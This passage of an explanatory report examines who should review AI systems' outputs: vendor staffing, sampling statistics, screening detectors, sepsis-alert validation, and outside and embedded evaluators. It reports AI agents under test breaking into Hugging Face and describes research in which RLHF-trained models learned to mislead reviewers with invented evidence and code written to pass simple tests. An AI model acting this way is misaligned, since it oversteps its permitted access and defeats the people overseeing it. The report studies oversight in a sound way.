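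The client pays more than the worker receives. Contractors receive 60 to 70 per cent of what customers spend through Mercor, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors. An expert paid $90 an hour would therefore cost the client between $129 and $150 an hour. Prolific, a British platform, charges a fee of 33 to 43 per cent on top of participants' pay, according to Sacra's *$350M/year Mercor for human personality*, though large AI developers now tend to buy a bundled service from it.

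### Nights, languages and surges

Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 full-time people, not counting cover for illness and holidays. If a developer in New York needs only one desk, it has to find people willing to work nights. In summer, a vendor with an office in Nairobi can cover 1 a.m. to 9 a.m. New York time with a shift from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. local time. Vendors don't always use the time difference so well. Grace's shift began at 3 p.m. New York time and kept her up all night.

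Task platforms can also reach people at odd hours. A contractor in Portugal told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier's emails about new tasks sometimes arrive at around 1 a.m., and that other people stay up to grab the work before morning. A client can probably find somebody awake at any time, but Outlier doesn't promise its contractors any work, and they don't promise to do any. That is good enough for clearing a backlog, but a user who may be in danger tonight needs a reviewer who is scheduled to be on shift.

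Vendors also claim to cover many languages. Sacra's *Human Data Vendors as Infrastructure*, which draws on an interview with Prolific's chief operating officer, reports that the platform has about 200,000 active participants in more than 40 countries, who together speak more than 80 languages. Facebook's moderators in 2020 understood just over 50. The comparison slightly overstates Prolific's advantage, because its total includes any language spoken by even a handful of participants, who may all be unavailable when a client needs them.

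The need for reviewers also rises and falls. Sama gives the example of a farming technology company whose annotators would have little to do outside the growing season. For overseers, work might increase after a bad update. Suppose a developer discovers that its latest model has been giving careless answers about drug interactions for a week, and wants people to recheck 200,000 replies. At five minutes each, the work takes about 16,700 hours. An in-house team of 40 would need more than ten weeks, by which time some users would have followed the bad advice. About 420 outside reviewers could finish in a week.

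Sacra says that single projects at Mercor can grow to more than 5,000 contractors, so a vendor could plausibly find that many people. At Mercor's average rate, they would cost the developer between $2.1 million and $2.5 million. They would also need instructions. A sensible developer would prepare these before the emergency, because during it the developer will need the pharmacists who could write them for the hardest cases.

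A client can quickly cut outsourced review capacity as well as add it. In April 2026 Sama announced more than 1,000 redundancies after Meta ended its work in Nairobi, and Meta lost whatever those workers had learned about its products.

### Specialists and a view from outside the product team

Developers need some experts for only a few hours a month. A kidney specialist who works six hours a month at $250 an hour costs $18,000 a year, far less than a specialist's salary, so a developer can afford a dozen specialists in different fields. Demand for experts seems to be growing, and PYMNTS reports that they now make up 30 per cent of Prolific's participants.

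OpenAI used outside specialists when it tested changes to ChatGPT in 2025. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to people in serious distress and compared the new model with older ones. In conversations about self-harm and suicide, they found 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, an earlier model. If each reply took ten minutes to review, the work would have taken about 300 hours. One in-house psychiatrist could have done that in two months, but OpenAI would then have had only one psychiatrist's opinion. The exercise tested a model and did not oversee live conversations, but a developer could arrange periodic checks of those in the same way.

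Specialists may not be as available as vendors' advertising suggests. Foody says AI developers want three to four times as many experts as Mercor can supply. He has a commercial interest in claiming high demand, but rates of $400 an hour also suggest a shortage. In a surge, several developers might want the same toxicologists at once.

Vendors' other claim about expertise is that outsiders notice things employees miss. Sama argues that annotators who know mainly one company's view of its data come to share that view, and that people with different experience can reveal its blind spots. This is a fair point, and it fits the worry that a pharmacist might grow lenient after a year among colleagues who dislike warnings. A vendor's reviewer who has never attended the product team's meetings may still be shocked by a reply the team has learned to accept.

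Sama also says that when people evaluate generative AI, consistency with a rubric matters more than individual judgement. Husain values an expert because her judgement goes beyond the rubric. They disagree partly because they have different jobs in mind. A developer that wants to know whether this month's model is better than last month's needs reviewers who apply the same standard both times. But reviewers who keep to a rubric will miss a fault that nobody has written down.

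A developer can test whether its in-house experts have blind spots with a small experiment. It gives the same 200 conversations to its own experts and to outsiders, without showing either group the other's verdicts, and studies the cases where they disagree. Some disagreements will arise because an outsider misunderstood the product. If the product team can't give a good reason to dismiss the rest, the developer has found a blind spot.

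### How many reviewers ChatGPT would need

Vendors' size matters most when a developer wants people to read every worrying conversation. In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. About 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, 0.15 per cent may be unusually attached to the chatbot, and 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The groups overlap, so the shares can't be added together. OpenAI calls this an initial analysis and warns that the numbers may change materially as its methods improve.

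ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gives the number with signs of suicidal planning as 1.2 million people a week. In September 2026 OpenAI cited 1.2 billion weekly users. If the share has stayed the same, which is an assumption, the sum now looks like this:

1.2 billion users × 0.15% = 1.8 million people a week

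1.8 million people × 5 minutes = 150,000 hours

150,000 hours ÷ 40 hours each = 3,750 full-time reviewers

The five minutes are a guess, and the result depends heavily on them. The work would take about 5,100 people at Zaicev's early pace of about 70 items a day, or about 1,000 at his later target of 350. Training, breaks and holidays would add to each figure. Five minutes may also be too few, because a person in crisis may write to a chatbot for hours.

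The yearly wage bill for 3,750 people varies even more. It would be about $10 million at Grace's salary, $117 million at Outlier's $15 an hour, and $702 million at Mercor's average of $90 an hour, before adding the vendor's charges.

Vendors have supplied people on this scale before, as Facebook's roughly 15,000 moderators show. Their advantages are that they already have offices in Nairobi, know how to recruit there and can spread their costs over several clients. Volume by itself is a weaker argument for outsourcing than it looks, because the reading takes just as long whoever employs the reader, and a large developer could open its own Nairobi office, much as Barrett wanted Facebook to do for its moderators.

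People also probably don't need to read all 1.8 million cases. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct people in danger to crisis helplines, and it has expanded access to those helplines. It also reroutes sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. If these measures usually work, reviewers need only check how often they fail, which takes far fewer people.

### What a small team can learn from a sample

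An in-house team can measure how often a chatbot fails by reading a random sample of conversations, so it doesn't need as many people as the vendor. If the team reads *n* conversations and finds no failures, there may still be some, but the result limits how common they can be.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that one random conversation is fine is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* are fine is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, statisticians usually set this chance at 5 per cent:

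(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after *n* random conversations without a failure, the team can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If the rate were any higher, a sample with no failures would occur less than one time in 20.

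| Random conversations read without finding a failure | Highest likely failure rate | Reading time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 8 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 250,000 hours |

For common failures Husain's 100 traces are enough, and no vendor could add much by reading another 100,000.

Rare failures are harder to rule out. One person would need more than a year to read 30,000 conversations, and finding no failures would still be consistent with a rate of one in 10,000. If 1.2 billion people use the chatbot and one in 10,000 receives a dangerous answer each week, that is 120,000 people a week. To rule out a rate above one in a million, the team would need about 120 people for a year. By then the developer would have changed the model several times, and the team could learn little about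 the new model from conversations with an old one.

The rule also assumes that the reader recognises every failure she reads. If she notices only half, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. In the lithium case, the vendor's reviewers had approved six dangerous replies among the 500 the evaluator rechecked. A clean report from those reviewers would have meant very little, however many replies they had read.

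The team can find rare faults with much less reading if it samples only from the conversations where they are likely to occur. Suppose the chatbot answers badly in one of every 100 conversations about suicidal planning. Since only 0.15 per cent of users have such conversations, the fault affects about 1.5 users in 100,000, or 18,000 people a week. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once in a random sample of all users, the team would have to read about 200,000 cases, which would take nearly 17,000 hours. If it could sample only from conversations about suicidal planning, it would need to read 300, which would take 25 hours.

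OpenAI also tests for rare failures instead of waiting for them to appear. It runs the model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, which it chose because they are likely to provoke bad answers. In October 2025, an automated grader judged 91 per cent of the new model's answers satisfactory, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version. A test like this produces dozens of failures to study in an afternoon. As OpenAI points out, it can't show how often users encounter such failures, because most real conversations are much easier.

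### How screening software changes the headcount

Sampling only conversations about suicidal planning requires finding them first, and at this scale only software can do that. The figure of 3,750 reviewers assumes that the software picks out all 1.8 million people and nobody else.

Real detectors miss some true cases and flag some false ones. Recall is the share of true cases that the software catches, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are true. A developer can usually improve one at the expense of the other. OpenAI compares the problem to medical testing. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones, because healthy people vastly outnumber the sick.

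The same thing happens with 1.2 billion users. The detectors in this table are hypothetical, and the reviewers again spend five minutes on each person the software flags.

| True cases the software catches | Other users it flags by mistake | People flagged each week | Reviewers needed | True cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 100 | 13.6 million | 28,300 | 180,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 2.8 million | 5,900 | 180,000 |
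| 60% | 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 million | 2,500 | 720,000 |

A detector that wrongly flags one user in 100 would require more than seven times the original 3,750 reviewers. About 88 per cent of what they read would be harmless, and people who see that many false alarms may start to dismiss real ones. An engineer who cuts the false alarms to one user in 1,000 reduces the number of reviewers needed by more than 22,000, a larger saving than any plausible change of vendor would bring.

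Software can shrink the queue further by ranking the 2.8 million flagged cases by seriousness. If people read only the top tenth, the developer needs about 590 reviewers, which a large company could employ itself. But the developer then relies on the ranking as well as the detector, and a quiet message from someone who has already made a plan may rank below a dramatic one from someone who hasn't.

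The developer could also make the detector stricter, as in the last row of the table. The queue falls to 1.2 million people, and the reviewers look more productive because nine out of ten flagged cases are now real. But the number of people who go unnoticed quadruples. The reviewers can't tell because they see only what the software sends them, so their verdicts measure its precision but not its recall.

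To find the missed cases, somebody must read conversations that the software did not flag. With the detector in the middle row, the 180,000 missed people make up about one in 6,650 of the unflagged users. By the rule of three, a team would have to read about 20,000 unflagged cases to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, which would take 42 people a week. To find about 100 missed cases, enough to see what they have in common, the team would have to read about 665,000.

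The team can look for missed cases with less effort by sampling cases that fell just below the detector's threshold, running a second detector of a different design, or following up complaints from users and their families. Each method finds only some of the missed cases, and all three miss a person whose words resemble nothing in either detector's training data and whose family never sees the chat. Missed cases also lower OpenAI's estimate of 0.15 per cent, while false alarms raise it.

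Vendors can help with this search because reading hundreds of thousands of ordinary conversations takes many people for a short time. But a developer that pays for reviews by the hour saves money whenever it makes its detector less sensitive, so the person who sets the detector's threshold should not be the one who has to pay the reviewers.

### Work that defenders of in-house review would outsource

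Husain would hand mechanical checks to a vendor only once the company's own people have worked out the rubric. For a chatbot, these checks might include whether the helpline number in a reply works in the user's country, or whether a link leads to the page it names. These questions have definite answers, and a pharmacist's time is too expensive to spend on them.

Sama, arguing from the vendor's side, recommends much the same order. It advises companies to label data in-house while they are still discovering odd cases, and to bring in a partner once the requirements are stable. A model in training may reach that point, but a chatbot in use changes with every update, and its users keep asking new things. A developer would therefore have to hand over one kind of check at a time and be ready to take it back. For example, a vendor might review questions about drug interactions once the guidelines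 cover them well, and the pharmacist might take over again for a few weeks after the next retraining.

The kidney specialist who has six hours a month would count as one of the company's own experts, in Husain's sense, if she talks to the engineers about what she finds, but she would hardly count if she only fills in a form.

Husain would outsource translation too. A translator could turn a Burmese conversation into English for the pharmacist within minutes. The developer should choose the translator carefully for a conversation about suicide, since people often speak of dying indirectly and a literal translation can lose the warning.

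## The case for deployers and independent outsiders

Unlike in-house reviewers and vendors' reviewers, deployers' staff and independent evaluators don't work for the developer, directly or indirectly. The argument for deployers is that software that works well in one place may work badly in another, and the staff there are best placed to notice. The argument for independent evaluators is that a developer shouldn't be the only judge of its own work.

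### A sepsis alert in different hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4 per cent rise in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Epic, which supplies electronic health records, therefore offers hospitals a model that reads a patient's record and warns staff when sepsis looks likely.

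Researchers usually measure such a model by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model gets 1, and a coin toss gets 0.5.

In 2021 Wong and colleagues published a test of Epic's sepsis model on patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. The test was an external validation, meaning that people outside the company ran the finished model on their own patients. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a paper on evaluating AI in health care, reports that they found an AUROC of 0.63, far below the performance Epic had advertised. At that AUROC, if 100 pairs each contained one patient with sepsis and one without, the model would rank about 37 pairs in the wrong order.

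Other hospitals got very different results from the same version. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests with scores from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83. Some of that spread may come from differences in how the researchers defined sepsis. Still, a hospital that had read only the most favourable study might have switched on an alert that was nearly useless on its wards.

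In November 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which is trained on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays at four large US health systems, where this version scored between 0.82 and 0.92. Local training may explain part of the improvement, though Epic also changed the type of model. Performance still varied considerably between institutions, and the model produced a large number of alerts, many of them false. The paper advises every hospital using it to test it locally, silence some alerts, and plan how staff will handle false alarms.

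Even a model that was equally accurate at every hospital would be more useful at some than at others, because hospitals treat different patients. In this invented example, the model catches 80 per cent of sepsis cases at every hospital and wrongly flags 15 per cent of patients without sepsis.

| Sepsis cases among 1,000 patients | Cases caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
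| 20 | 16 | 147 | 10% |
| 50 | 40 | 143 | 22% |
| 100 | 80 | 135 | 37% |

A nurse at the first hospital who ignored every alert would be right nine times in ten, so she would probably learn to ignore them. The developer can't choose one threshold that suits both her and a nurse at the third hospital. It doesn't know how many staff either hospital can spare to follow up an alert.

### When the patients change

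A local test goes out of date when the patients change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* compares alerts in the weeks before and after each health system's first case of Covid-19. Three weeks before that case, 953 of the hospitals' 10,159 daily patients (9 per cent) set off a sepsis alert. Three weeks after, 1,363 of 6,634 did (21 per cent). A nurse with 20 patients would have gone from about two alerts a day to about four.

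Michigan Medicine switched off its alert during the pandemic, as Finlayson and colleagues described in 2021. The model could not adapt to a changed patient population, according to the short account in *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*. A hospital can switch off an alert without changing the model, which only the developer can rebuild, but it then loses any true warnings the alert was still giving.

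A rise in alerts doesn't prove that a model has got worse. If people with minor complaints stayed at home, the remaining patients were sicker, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. To find out, somebody has to check the records of the patients who triggered alerts and count how many had sepsis. The hospital has those records and the doctors to interpret them, while the developer has only what the hospital sends it.

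Smaller changes can matter too. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* describes software that monitors the patient data a clinical model receives for changes. At one hospital, it detected a shift in 2015, when the number of BNP tests (which help to diagnose heart failure) changed, and another in 2018, when the number of D-dimer tests (which help to rule out blood clots) changed. It detected no shift when two other hospitals moved to a more sensitive troponin test for heart damage. An engineer at a software company would have no reason to know that a hospital had started ordering fewer blood tests. The head of the hospital's laboratory would know within days but might never guess that it mattered to a prediction model, so local oversight requires laboratory staff and the people who run the model to talk to each other.

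### Hospitals that can't check

Many hospitals don't do this work. Nong and colleagues (2025) found that among US hospitals using predictive models, 61 per cent evaluated their accuracy locally and 44 per cent assessed them for bias, according to *Moving beyond the benchmarks*. Well-resourced health systems did so more often than rural hospitals, hospitals in deprived areas and critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote. Patients with the fewest alternatives are therefore the most likely to be treated at a hospital that hasn't tested its models locally.

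Even the 61 per cent may overstate how well hospitals oversee their AI, because one check in the month of installation is not ongoing oversight. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* uses a more useful standard. Its survey covers accuracy, bias and monitoring after installation separately, and counts a hospital as doing each only if it does so for most or all of its predictive AI.

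Paying for a statistician would only partly help a small hospital, because it has too few patients. Suppose it treats 50 cases of sepsis a year and the alert catches 30 of them, or 60 per cent. The usual 95 per cent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.14

The true figure could plausibly be from 46 to 74 per cent. A hospital with 1,500 cases would know it to within about 2.5 percentage points. The small hospital could wait several years for more cases, but by then the developer would probably have replaced the model.

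Ten small hospitals that pooled their records would have 500 cases and a margin of error of about 4 points, and they could share one analyst. But a good average can hide the one hospital where the alert fails. Small hospitals might also rely partly on tests at bigger ones, since *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* reports that models carried over from academic hospitals to community hospitals, though not in the other direction. They shouldn't rely on that finding too heavily, because the results for Epic's first version varied so widely.

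Some checks need hardly any staff. Anyone keeping a weekly tally of alerts in spring 2020 would have seen the share of patients flagged more than double. A tally doesn't measure accuracy, but a small hospital can use it to decide when to ask for help. Doctors can also report cases where they disagree with the software, though this is only useful if somebody reads the reports. European law gives deployers some duties, and a hospital without specialists will need help from the developer or a larger partner to meet them.

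This argument assumes that there is a deployer separate from the developer. The woman who asked a chatbot about ibuprofen was at home, using the developer's own product, with no hospital involved. If a pharmacy chain had offered her the same chatbot, its pharmacists could have compared the replies with customers' prescriptions and found the lithium problem sooner. People who use a developer's chatbot directly have only the developer to rely on, unless someone independent checks the developer.

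### Why developers shouldn't be the only judges

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues for third-party audits of AI systems and for building institutions to support them. Inioluwa Deborah Raji also led the paper that proposed the SMACTR internal audit. The two positions are compatible, because employees can see more than outsiders, but their employer decides which problems they study and what the public hears about the findings.

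Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, concedes part of this. His company's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but he says "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a passage that Ball (2026) highlights in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. A long report can be accurate and still leave out an experiment that went badly.

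Outsiders have already found a weakness in one of those reports. METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses the abilities and risks of AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI speeding up AI research. METR judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the results were weak evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size, the framing and how finely the questions divided the possible answers, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated replies to such surveys. Anthropic's employees could have raised these objections, and some may have, but outside readers wouldn't have heard about it.

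Outside evaluators also know things the developer's staff don't. They bring specialist knowledge and can think of new ways to probe a system, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). But in the same report, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, said it was very difficult to make sure that test results reveal much beyond the settings of the test. Even an impartial evaluator who tested a sepsis model in Boston would know little about how it behaved in rural Kansas.

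### METR's August investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then invited outsiders to study what the agents had done. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of the investigation.

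OpenAI planned for them to spend two days at its offices at the end of July. It invited them back twice in August, first to clear up questions about the data and run more experiments, then to give them a fuller set of transcripts because they had pointed out gaps. The visits totaled six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Three people couldn't read all of that in that time, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

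OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's internal investigation and planned repairs. The outsiders could therefore say a good deal about how the agents behaved but almost nothing about whether OpenAI's managers had responded well.

METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits for its experiments. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the engagement. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they mark.

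Wijk and colleagues knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and they openly say this influenced some of their drafting and redaction choices. They stand by their substantive findings, but investigators who need a developer's invitation have to consider how their reports will affect future invitations.

### Embedded evaluators

Outside evaluators with ongoing access to a company wouldn't need a new invitation each time. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Unlike investigators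 brought in as METR was, evaluators already working inside the company might notice a problem that it hasn't announced or recognised.

Anthropic committed to the idea without waiting for its rivals. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said his company would adopt it too. At the end of the month, executives of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

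Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. By mid-October, six employees of the research organisation METR had office space, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other research organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms at length.

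| | METR at OpenAI, August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo at OpenAI, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Three people for six days | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | The agents' behaviour around the July break-in | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Main limits | Dates and questions agreed in advance | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI selects the staff and may withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons |
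| Publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR may question in public | OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Anthropic plans three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish. Those at the second level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may dispute publicly. METR has third-level access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Reuters also reported that both companies had at first sought significant control over what outsiders could publish.

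OpenAI has given each of its evaluators a separate job. METR will examine alignment (whether models do as they should) and monitoring, focusing on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training and mainly advise OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

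Most of this work concerns models in training or models that the developers' own staff use, and it doesn't replace reading live conversations. METR can't see customer data at Anthropic, so it couldn't recheck a sample of replies there the way the evaluator did in the lithium case. It could ask whether Anthropic has such a procedure and who acts on the results. Other audits do examine oversight of a system in daily use, such as the audit of Waymo's remote assistance for driverless cars.

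### Access on the developer's terms

Developers so far decide what evaluators can see, which limits what evaluators can report. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem free to talk to employees and none can read its internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an unapproved employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks staff interviews matter because employees can point out what evaluators are missing.

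Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the teams. OpenAI answers that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators may ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Those are reasonable points about a first attempt, and the evaluators will see far more than the public does. But the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised in September, and it leaves evaluators with less freedom than ordinary employees, who can question a colleague without first checking a list.

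Employees may also be reluctant to speak to outside evaluators, who can learn little from people who are afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues now fear that talking to outsiders could get them into trouble.

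Apollo's agreement with OpenAI also bars Apollo from publishing what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it weakens Apollo's conclusions, so readers can learn that information is missing but not what it is.

Payment is another difficulty. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should do this work while having other significant business with the developer. METR avoids the problem by refusing payment, but a nonprofit funded by donations can place only a limited number of people in companies. Accenture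 could supply many more, but it would have a vendor's interest in getting its contract renewed.

METR has tried to define adequate access, at least for investigating an incident. According to The Decoder, METR says outsiders should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts or reconstruct the events, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Readers can compare each agreement with this public list, but the list doesn't give METR any power to make a developer comply.

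A law could require AI companies to admit outside evaluators. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists embedded evaluators among five principles for future American legislation, alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on the speed of development. His comparison with banking depends on such a law, because a bank supervisor works for a regulator. Without one, an embedded evaluator at an AI company works under a contract with the company being examined or has access only because the company chose to grant it.

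## Whether expertise helps reviewers catch errors as models improve

Reviewers can act on a bad reply only if they recognise it, whether they are in-house experts, vendor staff or embedded evaluators. This gets harder as models improve, because the remaining mistakes are rarer and look more like good answers. In experiments, experts are generally misled by a model's mistakes less often than beginners are, but they still miss many.

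### Wrong answers that look right

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model until the second one scores its answers highly. This rewards answers that people approve of, which aren't always correct.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how such training affects reviewers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The reviewers were 35 experienced readers hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide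 whether a model's program worked. They could run it and write their own tests. No reviewer in either task knew whether an answer came from before or after the training.

| Task | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, model trained on ratings for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, model trained on general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
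| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely improved the models' correctness. With the model trained on ratings for the reading task, the readers' overall error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent. They had two answers to choose from, so random guessing would have given an error rate of about 50 per cent.

The reading model had become better at inventing evidence, quoting selectively and defending a wrong answer without contradicting itself. The programming model wrote code that was harder to follow but passed the few simple tests that reviewers tend to write. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, versus 540), so they weren't being careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct rather than for winning approval, the models misled people far less often. A developer that trains on the verdicts of weak reviewers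 may therefore make its next model harder for those reviewers to check.

The experiment doesn't show whether experts would have done better. All the participants had relevant skills, and Wen and colleagues note as a limitation that they didn't compare more and less capable reviewers. Time clearly mattered, since the official answers to the reading questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. Readers can therefore work out the right answer if they have long enough and can pool their judgements. The models were also much smaller than today's, so the exact rates no longer apply, but developers still train models on human approval.

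### Reviewers with a critic model

One response is to give reviewers a second model that looks for mistakes. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise code. To be sure there were bugs to find, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle ones into ChatGPT's answers and describe each bug.

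In the paper's example of such a fault, a program is supposed to open files only from a folder called "/safedir", but it checks only that the file's address begins with those characters. It would also open files from "/safedir2". A hurried reviewer might see the safety check and move on.

Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed the code, typically spending about 50 minutes on each answer. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did, as did ordinary ChatGPT. In blind comparisons, contractors preferred the model's critiques more than 80 per cent of the time. For mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, the figure was 63 per cent.

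McAleese and colleagues found that the contractors did worse than the models mainly because they made fewer comments. The second reason was missing knowledge, such as how a particular software library behaves, and the third was the difficulty of some bugs. Expertise would have helped, but apparently less than thoroughness. The researchers accept that some people could surely beat the models. They tested the contractors OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, who were annotators rather than overseers.

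Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own. So the human reviewer mainly removes false alarms, which takes enough knowledge to tell a real bug from a plausible but imaginary one. The reviewer will probably also miss a bug that CriticGPT misses.

### Doctors who follow wrong advice

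A reviewer who works with a model's advice may also trust it too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite one's own judgement or other evidence to the contrary. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. They made the first ten suggestions correct to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

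| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, experience changed accuracy by less than three percentage points. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to get the rating right, though they still got most of these cases wrong. An employer who tested reviewers only on routine cases would therefore see little reason to pay for experience.

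By the same arithmetic, expertise may seem less valuable as models improve. With 30 per cent of suggestions wrong, as in the last 40 images, the very experienced group would rate about 71 per cent of mammograms correctly and the inexperienced group about 62 per cent. If only one suggestion in 100 were wrong and the radiologists behaved in the same way, those figures would be about 82 and 79 per cent. But among 1,000 mammograms with ten wrong suggestions, the inexperienced group would still rate about eight of those ten incorrectly, compared with five or six for the very experienced group. The experts might do worse in practice, because people may check a system less carefully when it is nearly always right.

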